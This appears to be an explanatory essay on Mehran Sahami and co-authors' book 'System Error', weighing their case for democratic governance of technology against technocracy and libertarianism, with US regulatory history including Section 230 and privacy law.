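# Mehran Sahami's case for democratic governance of technology over technocracy and libertarianism

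## The book, its authors and the problem it sets out to solve

Mehran Sahami is a computer scientist at Stanford University and a former research scientist at Google. In 2021 he published *System Error: Where Big Tech Went Wrong and How We Can Reboot* with two Stanford colleagues, the philosopher Rob Reich and the political scientist Jeremy Weinstein. The book is about large technology companies such as Facebook, Google and Amazon, whose decisions affect billions of people. Sahami, Reich and Weinstein argue that many of these decisions are choices between competing values, and that democratic institutions, rather than technologists or an unregulated market, should settle them.

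A few terms recur in the argument. A *value trade-off* is a choice in which more of one good means less of another. For example, if only the sender and receiver can read a message, they have more privacy, but the police have less chance of learning about a planned attack. *Technocracy* is rule by people whose power comes from technical expertise, here mainly those who build and run technology. *Libertarianism* here means the view that individual choice and markets should govern technology, with as little state regulation as possible. An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in a transaction, such as the harm to people downstream when a factory pollutes a river.

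### Three authors and a course

Sahami's field is machine learning, the part of artificial intelligence in which programs find patterns in data instead of following rules a person wrote. His Stanford University faculty profile, *Mehran Sahami*, lists a 1998 paper on filtering junk email by Bayesian methods, which estimate from a message's contents how likely it is to be junk. He finished his doctorate a year later. The paper's date makes it unlikely that he did his work on spam at Google, as Garcia-Navarro said in *New Book Answers The Questions*, an NPR interview with Reich, Sahami and Weinstein. Google co-founder Sergey Brin recruited him when the company was a start-up, according to the three authors' published biographies for *System Error*. He returned to Stanford in 2007, oversaw computer science education there as associate chair until 2022, and has chaired the department since 2023.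 Bensen (2026), in *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford. What comes next?*, quoted him as chair in September 2026.

He is still close to the industry he criticizes. According to the same biographies, he advises start-ups and is a limited partner in several venture capital funds, which means he invests money but does not manage the investments. This may be relevant to readers because the book criticizes venture finance, among other things.

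Reich brought political philosophy to the book. He directed Stanford's Center for Ethics in Society when it came out, and later became a senior advisor to the United States AI Safety Institute under President Biden. Pinney (2026), in *Professor Rob Reich to serve on Newsom's AI advisory group*, reported that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, picked him in September 2026 for a board of four experts on the oversight of AI companies. Weinstein brought experience in government: he went to Washington with President Obama in 2009, worked in the White House, and later served as deputy to Samantha Power, the ambassador to the United Nations. He is now dean of Harvard Kennedy School, according to the school's page *Jeremy Weinstein*.

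The three wanted somewhat different things from the book. In the 2021 Stanford HAI interview *Rebooting the System*, Reich said that Weinstein hoped to help policymakers gain technical expertise, while Sahami was thinking of his students, people already working in technology, and investors. Reich wanted to show that citizens could make a difference.

The book began as a course. Stanford's computer science department had offered a class on computers and ethics for about thirty years, but by 2018 it was getting little attention. Lesiv (2018), in *CS + Ethics*, found that a student with only a bachelor's degree was teaching it that spring, and that nobody from the department had observed him in the first four weeks. The winter lecturer had asked his class of 150 how many of them expected to write software that would affect people's safety, and two raised their hands.

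Sahami had his own reasons for thinking this inadequate. He told Jordan, in *Charting an Ethical Course for Technology's Future*, that the number of computer science majors at Stanford had grown about fourfold in fifteen years, and that some students said they wanted to start a company but could not name a problem it would solve. In his and Reich's opening slides for the course, *CS 182*, Sahami also recalls seeing programmers in industry settle questions with social consequences in the code itself, often without noticing, for instance when they decided how to rank search results.

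In the redesigned course, each student therefore does programming work and writes a philosophy paper and a policy memo. In one early unit, students studied the case of Eric Loomis, a Wisconsin man whose prison sentence depended partly on a private company's secret formula for predicting whether he would offend again. They worked through the data that the news organization ProPublica had used to find the formula biased against Black defendants, and learned that people can define fairness in several ways. Sahami told Jordan that most students reported learning more from the philosophy paper than from any other assignment.

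The three began planning their joint course in 2016 and first taught it in the 2018–19 academic year, though accounts of when the teaching began differ. Weinstein told Garcia-Navarro that they came together in 2016, and the introduction to College Board's *Patching the Technology of Democracy* has them teaching the class from that year, while Stanford News' *We all have the power to shape the future of technology* gives 2018. In the College Board interview, Weinstein says that in 2016 they began looking for a way to counter what he calls tech utopianism on campus. Lesiv found them still writing the syllabus in May 2018, with the first class due that fall, and in April 2019 Stanford News' *Stanford tech ethics course urges students to move responsibly* (2019) described a course that had already run.

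In the winter of 2019 they also taught a version for adult students, which Stanford PACS, the university's center on philanthropy and civil society, describes as modeled on the undergraduate class. They tried out classes for people working in technology with the venture capital firm Bloomberg Beta. The undergraduate course drew about 300 students a year, by Weinstein's count, and about three months before the pandemic the three decided to bring the material to a wider audience. The book came out in September 2021. Weinstein has since left Stanford, but the syllabus for *CS182* lists Reich and Sahami as its teachers in the winter of 2025–26.

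### Three causes

In *System Error*, The Browser's interview with all three authors, Weinstein summarized their explanation for why a few companies came to make so many choices for everyone else. He cited the optimization mindset of technologists, who maximize one outcome and ignore the others; a way of financing companies that rewards scale; and the "deliberate indifference" of politicians.

Venture capital funds buy stakes in young companies in the hope that a few will become enormous, so a founder who takes their money has strong reasons to reach as many users as possible, quickly. In Weinstein's account, the product therefore spreads through society before anyone understands its effects. By political indifference he means that the United States has left internet companies with few binding rules since the 1990s, a situation he calls a "regulatory oasis."

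These causes matter mostly in combination. An engineer who picks a poor measure for a product with a hundred users does little harm. But venture money can help the same product reach a billion users, and without rules, nobody outside the company can insist on a different measure.

### How the optimization mindset works

Optimization is an ordinary technique in computer science. An engineer writes an objective function, a formula that scores every possible result, and the program searches for the result with the highest score. The authors do not object to this technique, and they credit the drive for efficiency with new vaccines and better distribution of medicines, among other things. They use the term *optimization mindset* for the habit of treating every problem as one of maximizing a measurable goal. One of their Stanford colleagues, they write, tells students that everything in life is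 an optimization problem.

Their main illustration is Soylent, a meal replacement. The opening chapter of *System Error*, in Perlego's online edition, tells how Rob Rhinehart, a Silicon Valley engineer, came to resent the time and money he spent on food. He first chose a goal, to nourish the body with as little cost and effort as possible. A computer or a laboratory scale cannot measure "nourishment" directly, so he needed a proxy, a quantity that stands in for the goal, and he drew up a list of more than thirty nutrients from textbooks and government materials. He then maximized that proxy by mixing a powder that supplied the nutrients cheaply and quickly. He lived on the powder for a month in 2013 and later sold it as Soylent. The list leaves out the taste of a meal, the company at the table and the cultural traditions behind a dish, so a product that scores perfectly on it can lack all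 of them.

Reich applies the same reasoning to Facebook in the Stanford HAI interview. The company said it aimed to connect people, but it mainly measured success by the number of people on the platform. Someone could sign up and scroll every day without becoming closer to anyone, and the company would still count that as a success.

A proxy can also introduce bias that nobody intended. In their summary of *System Error*, Reich, Sahami and Weinstein describe how Amazon set out in 2014 to screen job applications with machine learning. The goal was to find good candidates, but the available data showed whom earlier recruiters had hired. In practice, the program scored applicants by their similarity to past hires, and it marked down résumés that contained the word "women." Sahami told Garcia-Navarro that Amazon's own team found the bias, tried to remove it, could not remove all of it and scrapped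 the system. He worried about systems that nobody has audited, since even a company with Amazon's skills could not repair this one.

Sahami's own example is YouTube. In the College Board interview, he pointed out that the company tries to maximize the time people spend watching videos, because more viewing means more advertisements and more revenue. He supposed that most parents would say their children already spend far too much time on the site. He was arguing against the idea that the public can leave such decisions to YouTube because its staff are the experts in online video. They may well be experts, but the company has a financial interest in more viewing, whatever parents want for their children.

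Sahami offered no survey of parents, and his point about incentives does not need one. But the example complicates the diagnosis. Facebook's user count was a poor measure of the company's stated goal, and a thoughtful engineer might have found a better one. Watch time, however, is a rather good measure of what YouTube's owners want. A better measure would not help the parents, because they and the company disagree about the goal.

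Sahami appears to think that the blame due to the mindset is hard to separate from the blame due to the profit motive. Speaking to Garcia-Navarro about the internal Facebook documents that had just reached the press, he observed that executives who learned of the harms kept maximizing the same metrics because those metrics brought in the revenue. If he is right, ignorance of what the proxy leaves out cannot be the whole explanation. Teaching engineers to notice the omissions would help somewhat in cases like Amazon's, where the company did not want to discriminate. It would probably help less at YouTube, where the people who notice would still have to persuade executives to accept a loss.

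### What scale changes

Sahami and his co-authors concede that Soylent hurts nobody. People who enjoy dinner can ignore it, and some busy people are glad of it. They object when a technology becomes so widespread that avoiding it is no longer practical, because people then have no alternative to the goal its designer chose.

Families disagree about how much television a child should see, and before online video each could more or less act on its own view. A parent can still forbid YouTube, but can't keep the site and have its recommendations maximize something other than watch time. The company makes that choice for every household, including those that would have chosen differently.

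Large platforms also affect people who never signed up. Sahami told Stanford News in 2021 that someone who stays off social media still lives among people who have absorbed the misinformation on it. This is an externality, since the non-user took no part in the exchange between the platform, its users and its advertisers. Privacy also changes as the number of users grows. A person may be happy to share a detail with friends, Sahami said, but if a large fraction of the planet can see it, and those people's details are equally exposed, then a large fraction of the planet has lost its privacy. He wants engineers to think about this before they have a billion users.

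The book's most disputed example of imposed values is DoNotPay, a company founded by the Stanford graduate Joshua Browder that helps drivers escape parking tickets at the click of a button. Browder calls the tickets a tax on the most vulnerable. Reich and colleagues reply that tickets also keep cars away from fire hydrants and out of spaces for disabled people, and that they pay for city services. Washington Free Beacon's *Reboot Required*, a critical review, finds this an odd grievance for a book about the power of large corporations, since DoNotPay helps ordinary citizens through an opaque and often infuriating procedure. The review has a point, because a city that depends on people not contesting their fines has created its own problem, and the book should have said so. But the example does support the narrower claim that a private company has made a decision that benefits its customers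 without asking the people who may lose access to a hydrant or parking space they need.

In the concluding lecture of the 2019 course, Weinstein listed some of the values that conflict in cases like these, including equality, privacy, security and freedom, and asked, "who weighs these values and how?" Reich and Sahami later put the same question to new students in their slides. Engineers cannot answer it with better engineering, because they can start optimizing only after somebody has decided what to optimize for. At present, someone at the company usually decides. Individual users could also decide, by choosing which products to accept, or the public could, through elected government.

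## Why neither technologists nor individual choice should decide

Sahami, Reich and Weinstein want elected government to make these decisions. Put step by step, their argument is roughly this:

1. People who design a widely used technology have to choose between values, such as privacy and public safety.
2. Once the technology is hard to avoid, their choice also binds people who would have chosen differently.
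3. Technical skill does not entitle anyone to choose for those people.
4. Those people cannot make the choice themselves by accepting or refusing products one at a time.
5. Democratic institutions can settle disagreements about values fairly.
6. Therefore democratic institutions should make the choice.

The cases of YouTube and Facebook already support the claims about design and scale. In *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, and Huq, a law professor, similarly expect future conflicts over AI rules to involve disagreements about values as well as technical matters. Many design choices, such as fixing a bug that crashes an app, involve no trade-off between values, and the argument doesn't apply to them.

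### What technical skill can settle

In the College Board interview, Sahami distinguished expertise in technology and business from knowing what is right for society. He said the profit motive brings the two into conflict, as it does at YouTube.

A conflict of interest is a serious problem, but it has remedies that leave technologists in charge. A nonprofit could run the platform, or the engineers could give up their shares. So the case against technocracy also needs a reason to think that engineers without a conflict of interest would be the wrong people to decide.

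An invented example may help. Suppose a social network gives each post a score for engagement, meaning how much people click and comment on it, and another for accuracy, both between 0 and 1. It then ranks posts by

w × engagement + (1 − w) × accuracy,

where w is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much engagement counts. Post A is a lively rumor, with 0.9 for engagement and 0.2 for accuracy. Post B is a careful news report, with 0.5 and 0.8. A's total is 0.2 + 0.7w and B's is 0.8 − 0.3w, so A ranks first only if w is greater than 0.6. With w at 0.7, the rumor wins by 0.69 to 0.59. With w at 0.5, the news report wins by 0.65 to 0.55.

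Engineers can measure engagement and test how many more people believe the rumor when w rises. Those results should inform the choice of w, but neither they nor any further data can determine how much extra enjoyment would make up for a few thousand more people believing something false. An engineer who proposes the value of w that keeps the most users after a year has only picked another goal. The company cannot avoid choosing either. The three authors pointed out to Stanford News that some platforms have ranked posts by how often people click on them. Ranking posts this way amounts to setting w at 1.

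Encrypted messaging is a real case of the same kind. WhatsApp and Signal have put privacy ahead of public safety. Apple gave more weight to safety in 2021, when it announced that it would scan photos uploaded to iCloud, its storage service, for images of child sexual abuse. It later dropped the plan. Reich discussed both cases in Denizen's *Aligning Big Tech with Rob Reich and Jeremy Weinstein*, a podcast episode that he and Weinstein recorded in 2021 without Sahami. His complaint applies to both, because each time a company chose the balance between privacy and safety for everyone.

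Technical knowledge matters more here than in the ranking example. Many cryptographers argue that any way in built for the police will sooner or later let in criminals and foreign spies. If they are right, giving up privacy also reduces security somewhat, so there is much less of a trade-off between the two. Voters would need experts to tell them whether this is so. Weinstein told College Board that people can weigh the values without being technologists, but that technical knowledge helps explain where a trade-off comes from and what a different design could do about it.

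A company might respond by hiring philosophers. Sahami's answer, which he credits to Reich, is that Mark Zuckerberg controls the speech environment for about three billion people, and building a platform did not make him an expert on who should have free speech rights. Even if he were an expert, Sahami said, Americans do not let one person make all the decisions about who may speak. The second point is stronger because it would still apply to a company full of ethicists. It depends on people's equal standing, so it will not persuade someone who cares only about results.

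### A dinner in Silicon Valley

Some technologists seem to judge governments by results. Reich told Denizen about a dinner, four or five years earlier, at which well-known people from Silicon Valley discussed creating a place, perhaps an island, devoted to the fastest possible progress in science and technology. Several sincerely proposed using Google's hiring test to decide who could become a citizen. When Reich asked whether the place would be a democracy, almost everyone said no, saying that democracy inhibits rapid progress. They wanted a "benevolent technocrat" in charge. In the book's version of the story, quoted by Kirkus Reviews, a guest says, "Democracy is too slow, and it holds science back."

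This is one man's recollection of unnamed people discussing a hypothetical place, so it is weak evidence of what technologists generally believe. But similar ideas have appeared elsewhere. Chicago Booth Review's *Is Silicon Valley Turning Fascist?* (2025) reports that powerful people in Silicon Valley and Washington have cited the "Dark Enlightenment," a philosophy that rejects liberal democracy as an outdated software system. *Can Big Tech Serve Democracy?* (Farrell and Weyl, 2021) mentions a much milder proposal from Google's Sergey Brin, that the winners of national elections should leave their parties and govern as independents. His proposal would make sense if party conflict were a confusion that reasonable people could get past, but it makes less sense if the parties want different values of w.

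The guests' plan is easier to defend if everyone on the island came for the sake of science, because they would largely agree on the goal and a skilled manager might well serve it better than a parliament. Even then, the residents would presumably disagree about how dangerous an experiment could be, or how much to spend on schools. And no existing country can admit only people who share a goal.

Weinstein has seen the same assumption in the classroom. He told Nonprofit Quarterly that when a class tried to define the public interest, one student reasoned that they were a member of the public, so anything in their own interest must be in the public interest.

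### What individual choice can settle

Sahami also argues against leaving these decisions to individuals. He told The Browser that the libertarian idea that people who dislike Facebook's policies can leave "is part of what actually creates the problem." As he explained to College Board, users can either accept a product or refuse it, and once they accept the terms of service, the company can do more or less what it likes. If people respond to every bad policy by leaving, nobody asks for a better one.

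Sahami compares technology to driving. In a country without traffic rules, people who complained would be told to drive carefully or stay at home. Careful driving would help a little, but no driver can create a lane or a stop sign alone. Regulation introduced both and made driving safer for everyone, and people can still choose whether to drive. Sahami suggests that the equivalents for technology would include privacy rules and ways for outsiders to inspect the algorithms that select what people see.

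This is a good reply to anyone who thinks every rule makes people less free, but it helps less with the disputes in the book. Drivers lose almost nothing by keeping to the same side of the road, so hardly anyone objects to that rule. A rule about which posts a platform may promote takes something from the people who write or like reading the posts it excludes. Speed limits are a closer comparison because they trade travel time against lives, and people often argue about them.

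Leaving a platform does even less about harm that comes through other people. Sahami's observation that misinformation affects those who stay off social media is probably his best argument against relying on individual choice, because most libertarians accept that the state may stop one person from harming another. But a false story, unlike a factory's water pollution, usually does harm only after somebody believes it and acts on it, for instance by voting. A libertarian can reply that the believer is responsible, and that a government with the power to protect people from their neighbors' mistaken beliefs would be more dangerous than the beliefs. Weinstein may be right, as he told Denizen, that the scale of the harm is profound, but its scale does not establish who is responsible for it.

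Computer History Museum's *Rebooting Big Tech* (2021) describes an event at which the audience asked whether the public had already decided by freely adopting the technology. Reich, Sahami's co-author, replied that Facebook had over three billion active users and that one man controlled the information on it. He said that private power on that scale needs scrutiny, and that nobody should treat systemic problems as choices for individual consumers. This does not quite answer the question, because customers can freely give someone enormous power.

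Sahami's account of take-it-or-leave-it terms gives a better reply. Joining Facebook shows that a person prefers the whole of Facebook to no Facebook, but not that they approve of how it ranks posts or handles data. The same reply applies to Yascha Mounk's remark that the rapid take-up of AI by paying customers suggests they think, rightly or wrongly, that they are getting some value from it. They surely do think so, and a regulator should take that into account, but their subscriptions are weak evidence of what they think about any particular decision in the product's design.

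Greg Beato, who wrote a book about AI with LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman, makes a more ambitious case for choice in a podcast from Undark (2025). He argues that people value different things and that technology should give them more ways of living as it becomes more powerful. He would allow regulation in response to perceived risks, but never preemptively. Individual choice is a serious alternative to voting because a vote leaves the losing side with a result it did not want. In the ranking example, the company could let each user set w.

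Sahami wants something like this for privacy. He told Stanford News that companies should explain the options clearly and stop burying the settings five screens down. But a personal setting would not solve everything. Someone who sets w to 1 will still pass rumors on to other people, and a company that loses advertising revenue from the setting may not offer it unless a law requires it. The authors' summary of *System Error* therefore recommends combining regulation with personal choice. Their disagreement with Beato seems to be mainly about timing. Weinstein told Nonprofit Quarterly that governments should test the effects of technologies before they are so widely used that everyone feels the harm.

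### Democracy as a referee

Reich thinks the dinner guests misunderstood what democracy is for. A government cannot maximize anything for citizens who disagree about the goal, so it is a mistake to criticize it as a poor optimizer. He compares democracy to a referee. Democracy gives people an equal voice in settling their disagreements, can keep changing the rules as their preferences change, and guards against the worst outcomes.

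Suppose three citizens have to set a single w for a feed they share. They want 0.4, 0.5 and 0.95, and each prefers values closer to their own. If they vote on the options two at a time, 0.5 beats every alternative, because two citizens prefer it to anything higher and two prefer it to anything lower. The news report then ranks first. Everyone had one vote, and they can vote again if the feed turns out to be dull, though nobody has discovered the correct w. If they average their three numbers instead, they get about 0.62, and the rumor ranks first. Both procedures give each citizen an equal say, so fairness alone does not determine which one to use, even though the choice can change the outcome.

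It is less clear whether Reich and Weinstein have shown that democracy is good at governing technology or only that the alternatives are worse. Weinstein mostly argues by comparison. When College Board asked whether democracy was obsolete, he answered, "obsolete as compared to what?" The alternatives he named to The Browser were a king, the Pope and companies. Denizen's host, Jenny Stefanotti, brought up another, Facebook's Oversight Board, an outside panel whose rulings on disputed posts bind the company. Facebook set up the board and pays for it, and citizens cannot vote its members out. Weinstein could reasonably prefer a government for those reasons, but comparing democracy with rule by a king does not show that it is better than such a board.

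Reich argues that democracy gives everyone's interests equal status, which is a reason to favor it that does not depend on the alternatives. Someone who accepts this has grounds to prefer a vote even to the ruling of a wise technocrat. But this reason does not support the claim about guardrails, which is a prediction about results. Democracies sometimes choose badly, and the authors blame American democracy for failing to restrain technology companies.

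Farrell and Weyl, who broadly admire the book, agree that optimization cannot reconcile conflicting views of the world. They add that people disagree about the terms of a problem as well as the weights. Some see racism as a matter of individual preferences, for example, and others as an arrangement of social forces, and no value of the weight w captures that difference. They also note that *System Error* opens with the storming of the U.S. Capitol on January 6, 2021, but in their view it does not say what should happen next. This is a serious gap, because democracy can only settle a dispute if the people involved accept the decision.

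Technologists can also influence the government that is supposed to regulate them. In December 2024 Elon Musk helped defeat a spending bill in Congress and announced on X, the social network he owns, that the voice of the people had triumphed. Farrell, in *Reining in Our Tech God-Emperors*, replies that the voice was Musk's own, amplified by his platform. Sahami told Stanford News (2024) that the power of information is at least as great as the power of the atom, because information affects how people make decisions. If so, it affects their votes as well as their purchases, which is a reason to distrust elections as well as consumer choice. Reich concedes part of this, saying that the industry's products have helped create the dysfunction in national politics. Voters still have one advantage over consumers, who can stop using a product but can't change the rules for everybody.

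### Regulators, parking tickets and speech

A critical review in the Washington Free Beacon accepts much of the book's argument about concentrated power in Silicon Valley but accuses its authors of trusting government too easily. Its main example is Lorena Gonzalez, a California assemblywoman whom the reviewer calls one of the book's heroes. She pushed for a law to reclassify gig workers, such as Uber and Lyft drivers. According to the review, she cheered when 200 people lost jobs that she thought were never good, and went ahead despite an outcry from the workers affected. The reviewer suggests that this, too, is "mindless optimization."

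If the account is fair, the objection is a good one. Lawmakers can fixate on a single goal as easily as engineers can, and Reich's view of democracy's purpose does not change the habits of the people in it. Later events support him better. In November 2020, California's voters passed Proposition 22, which exempted app-based drivers from the law. Facebook's users cannot overrule Zuckerberg in this way, because he controls the company through shares with extra votes. But Uber, Lyft and other companies had spent roughly $200 million on the campaign, so it is hard to say whether the result reflected the public's judgment or the companies' spending.

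The reviewer also complains that the book replaces one set of experts with another, government bureaucrats instead of content moderators. The authors do want more technical expertise in government. They can answer that officials work under politicians whom voters can remove, and that experts should supply facts while a wider public weighs the values. This is a real difference in principle, but the objection still has some force because in practice a voter gets one vote every few years on hundreds of issues, and an official who has to turn a word like "accuracy" into a rule will end up setting something like w.

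DoNotPay, the app for contesting parking tickets, poses more of a problem for the authors' argument than the review suggests. Elected governments make parking rules for the reasons the authors give, but they also give drivers a right to contest tickets, and the app makes that right easier to use. Sahami told Nonprofit Quarterly that people need a meaningful way to challenge decisions made by algorithms. It is hard to see why making it easier to challenge a city's decisions should then be a threat to society. The authors could argue that the app lets people escape tickets they deserve, but they would need evidence about how many of the appeals have merit.

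Speech is the hardest case for the authors. By the reviewer's account, the book proposes laws against online mobs that attack journalists, and wants platforms to reduce the spread of posts that fail a fact-check. The reviewer answers that the government should police expression only within strict limits. Sahami's point that Americans do not let one person decide who may speak is little help here, because they do not let a majority decide it either. The First Amendment takes many of these choices away from elected politicians. The authors can, and probably should, count courts and constitutional rights among their democratic institutions, but in many disputes about speech, those institutions have already left the decision to the platforms. Reich told Denizen that speech is a far more complicated problem than taxing digital advertising, but he did not explain how to resolve it.

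Weinstein also overstates the argument when he says that people who disparage regulation are in effect disparaging democracy. An elected legislature can decide not to regulate an industry, and its voters may approve. American politicians did roughly that with internet companies in the 1990s.

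## How the United States came to leave technology companies largely unregulated

Weinstein told Denizen that leaving internet companies largely unregulated was "a deliberate choice" by President Clinton and Vice President Gore, who wanted the United States to lead in building the internet and believed that oversight would hold the industry back. The more familiar explanation is that technology changed too fast for lawmakers to keep up. If that were the only reason, there would be little point in blaming anyone, and future technologies would probably go unregulated too.

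Weinstein gives most of the history in the authors' joint interviews. Sahami says more about one assumption behind the policy, that companies would restrain themselves. He told Nonprofit Quarterly that the public cannot count on them to do so.

### The race between disruption and democracy

Sahami and his co-authors call the larger pattern a race between disruption and democracy, and they wrote about it in The Atlantic in September 2021, in *Democracy Is Losing Its Race With Disruption*. As Weinstein described the pattern at the Computer History Museum, private companies develop a new technology, and one of them comes to dominate because the infrastructure is expensive to build. As the harm becomes visible, that company uses its political influence to protect its position. Government eventually regulates, but the rules stay fixed while the industry changes, until reformers get another chance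 to change them.

The telephone fits this pattern fairly well. After Alexander Graham Bell's main patents expired in the 1890s, thousands of small companies entered the business. AT&T bought many of them and refused to connect others to its long-distance lines. Congress gave a federal agency power over telephone rates in 1910, and in 1934 it created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to oversee the industry. AT&T remained dominant for another fifty years, until an antitrust suit led to its breakup in 1984. Congress waited until 1996 to rewrite the telephone laws.

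The same history is also a warning about regulation, since a democracy can apparently regulate a company and still leave it dominant. AT&T's president, Theodore Vail, came to accept regulation, and rules that discouraged competitors suited his company well. Jamison, in *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30*, writes of "decades of government-sanctioned monopolies" before the 1996 reform.

The telegraph is better evidence that Americans had a choice. In 1842, before the country had a working electric line, a House committee recommended funding Samuel Morse's experiment so that the government could secure "the regulation of a system" that someone might otherwise monopolize, according to History of Computer Communications. Congress paid $30,000 for a trial line but later left the business to private companies. European governments put the telegraph under their post offices, according to Technics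 History's *One System, Universal Service?* (2018). France had banned unauthorized telegraphs in 1837. Britain let private companies operate for decades, then imposed state control in 1868 after the public became unhappy with the two that dominated.

Weinstein's explanation of dominance fits companies that run wires to homes better than it fits websites. Facebook benefits mainly because people join the network their friends already use, and it did not need to run cable to every house.

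### What Congress did in 1996

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 ended one of these cycles and began another. It brought the long-delayed reform of telephone law and set terms for the internet industry while that industry was small.

Under the Act, a *telecommunications service* carries a customer's messages without changing them. An *information service* lets people store, process or retrieve information over a telecommunications link. Companies that offer telecommunications services are common carriers, so they must serve anyone who asks, at reasonable prices and without unreasonable discrimination. Companies that offer only information services have none of these duties. A telephone company can't cut off a call because it dislikes the conversation, but a website can refuse to show a post.

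The FCC had made nearly the same distinction in 1980, when it decided to regulate basic transmission but not computer services. So the choice was older than Weinstein suggests, and Clinton and Gore were partly continuing it.

Parts of the Act aged badly. *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30, Part 2*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, faults Congress for keeping separate rules for cable, telephone and broadcasting companies just as their businesses were merging. In 1999 Justice Antonin Scalia called the Act "in many important respects a model of ambiguity." Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* says that lawmakers in periods of such change tend to define the future in terms of what they already know.

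Section 230 is the part that matters most to social media. *The Future of Online Expression and Innovation Depends on Robust Section 230* (Inserra, 2026), a defense of the law published by the libertarian Cato Institute, traces it to two lawsuits. In 1991 a federal court dismissed a libel claim against the online service CompuServe because it had no reason to know the contents of a newsletter it carried. In 1995 a New York court held a rival service, Prodigy, responsible for a user's post that accused a brokerage of fraud. The court treated Prodigy as an editor because it had content guidelines and removed some posts. A company that moderated its message boards therefore took a greater legal risk than one that ignored them.

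Republican congressman Chris Cox and Democratic congressman Ron Wyden wrote Section 230 to remove that risk. Its two main protections are that courts may not treat a website as "the publisher or speaker" of something another person posted, and that a website is not liable for removing, in good faith, material it considers objectionable.

The first major case on Section 230 began after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, when someone posted advertisements on America Online for items with slogans celebrating the attack. The advertisements gave the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them, and angry callers threatened him. America Online took posts down when he complained, but new ones kept appearing. He sued the company, and in 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 barred the claim. Zeran could still have sued the author of the posts, but the author was anonymous.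 In the terms of *System Error*, the harm that the law left Zeran to bear was an externality.

The protection does not apply to federal criminal law or intellectual property, and in 2018 Congress added an exception for sex trafficking. Companies also remain responsible for what they write themselves. According to Inserra, the classified advertising site Backpage lost its protection in later rulings because it had rewritten advertisements to hide their illegality. It is less clear whether Section 230 covers a platform's decision to recommend a post. The Supreme Court declined to rule on the section in a 2023 case about terrorist videos, and *Interpreting the Ambiguities of Section 230* is about the Court's failure to clarify the law.

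Critics sometimes blame Section 230 for too much. Most false stories on social media break no law, so people who object to them would usually have no case even if Congress repealed it. Section 230 also has little to do with the data companies collect about their users.

### The missing privacy law

Weinstein told Garcia-Navarro that the United States protects health and educational records, but had made "no explicit effort" to weigh privacy against what big technology companies can learn from people's data. The Congress that passed the Telecommunications Act knew how to legislate on privacy, because in the same year it also passed the law that led to federal rules on medical privacy. Weinstein overstates the point a little, since a 1998 law requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13.

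The Clinton administration relied on companies to regulate themselves in protecting adults' privacy online. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) concluded that this was not working well enough and asked Congress for an online privacy law, but Congress did not pass one. That inaction is stronger evidence of a political choice than anything in the 1996 Act, because by then a federal agency had identified the problem and proposed a remedy. The FTC could still act against unfair or deceptive practices, such as a company breaking its own privacy policy, so companies that promised little faced less risk of enforcement.

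When *System Error* came out, Rob Reich, Mehran Sahami and Jeremy Weinstein told Stanford News that the United States had no equivalent of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, and that state laws like California's were not enough. Reich told Denizen that he expected companies to push for a federal law to avoid complying with fifty different state laws. Many did, but they wanted it to replace the state laws, and California's representatives did not want to give up stronger protections. A House committee approved a bill in 2022 by 53 votes to 2, but the full House never voted on it. Another attempt failed in 2024.

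Weinstein said the European Union began with much the same attitude as the United States and "simply woke up" about five years sooner, prompted by Edward Snowden's revelations of American surveillance in 2013. This account does not fit the dates well, because the Union adopted a general data protection law in 1995 and the European Commission proposed the GDPR in January 2012. The revelations probably helped the GDPR pass. But the 1995 law supports Weinstein's main argument better than his own account does, because it shows that governments could regulate the use of personal data before the large platforms existed.

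### Ideology, lobbying and the wish for growth

Sahami told Nonprofit Quarterly that libertarianism is part of Silicon Valley's ethos. Reich, in an interview with Denizen, traced this libertarianism to John Perry Barlow's "Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace," which denied that governments had any authority online. Reich argued that founders with these views employ engineers who optimize, so their companies end up optimizing for less government, though he admitted this account was reductive.

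This may describe what founders wanted, but Congress did not share Barlow's view. He published the declaration in February 1996 to protest the Telecommunications Act, which included criminal penalties for indecent material online. The Supreme Court struck down most of those provisions the next year. The internet's freedom from speech rules is therefore due more to the First Amendment than to politicians who opposed regulation on principle.

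One of Sahami's memories also suggests that people in technology could dislike regulation simply because it might reduce the fortunes they expected to make, whatever their political philosophy. In the late 1990s, he interviewed at a start-up whose founder had no questions for him but promised that "we're all going to be fucking rich."

Lobbying is a weak explanation for the lack of regulation in the 1990s. Weinstein told Denizen that he did not think companies had captured the government then, though they came to do so as they grew. Google was founded in 1998 and Facebook in 2004. There was some lobbying in 1996, when telephone companies and online services such as America Online had interests to defend. For the later period, Weinstein's evidence at the Computer History Museum was mostly that Congress let its own technical expertise decline and relies on experts supplied by lobbyists. This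 gives companies a means of influence, but it does not show which laws they stopped.

There is much better evidence that both parties wanted growth. Section 230 commits the United States to preserving the internet's "vibrant and competitive free market." The Telecommunications Act passed the House by 414 to 16 and the Senate by 91 to 5. Ajit Pai, who chaired the FCC under President Trump, told Reason that Clinton's "light-touch framework" lasted through the Bush administration and six years of Obama's. Pai was defending his plan to deregulate internet access providers, so he had reason to stress the consensus, but the votes support him. Weinstein adds that deregulation was already popular in the 1980s, in finance as well as technology, and that Democrats came to see Silicon Valley as an ally.

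Weinstein also concedes that the social harms were not evident when the policy began. If so, the original decision was much easier to defend than the decision to keep the policy. The wish for growth explains the original decision well, but it became a weaker explanation for keeping the policy as the companies grew rich and complaints accumulated. Weinstein says naive optimism about technology lasted into the Obama administration, in which he served. After that, lobbying and disagreements like the one over state privacy laws seem more important.

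### Whether "vacuum" is the right word

Clinton's Justice Department brought an antitrust suit against Microsoft in 1998, and Sahami told an audience at the Computer History Museum that the company changed its behavior afterward. His example suggests that government was more active than people imply when they describe a regulatory vacuum, or than Weinstein implied when he told Denizen that it had been "entirely absent." But existing law had a serious gap. Rose (2021) points out in *After the Disruption*, a review of *System Error*, that antitrust law focuses on protecting consumers from high prices, so it is poorly equipped to deal with platforms that are free to use.

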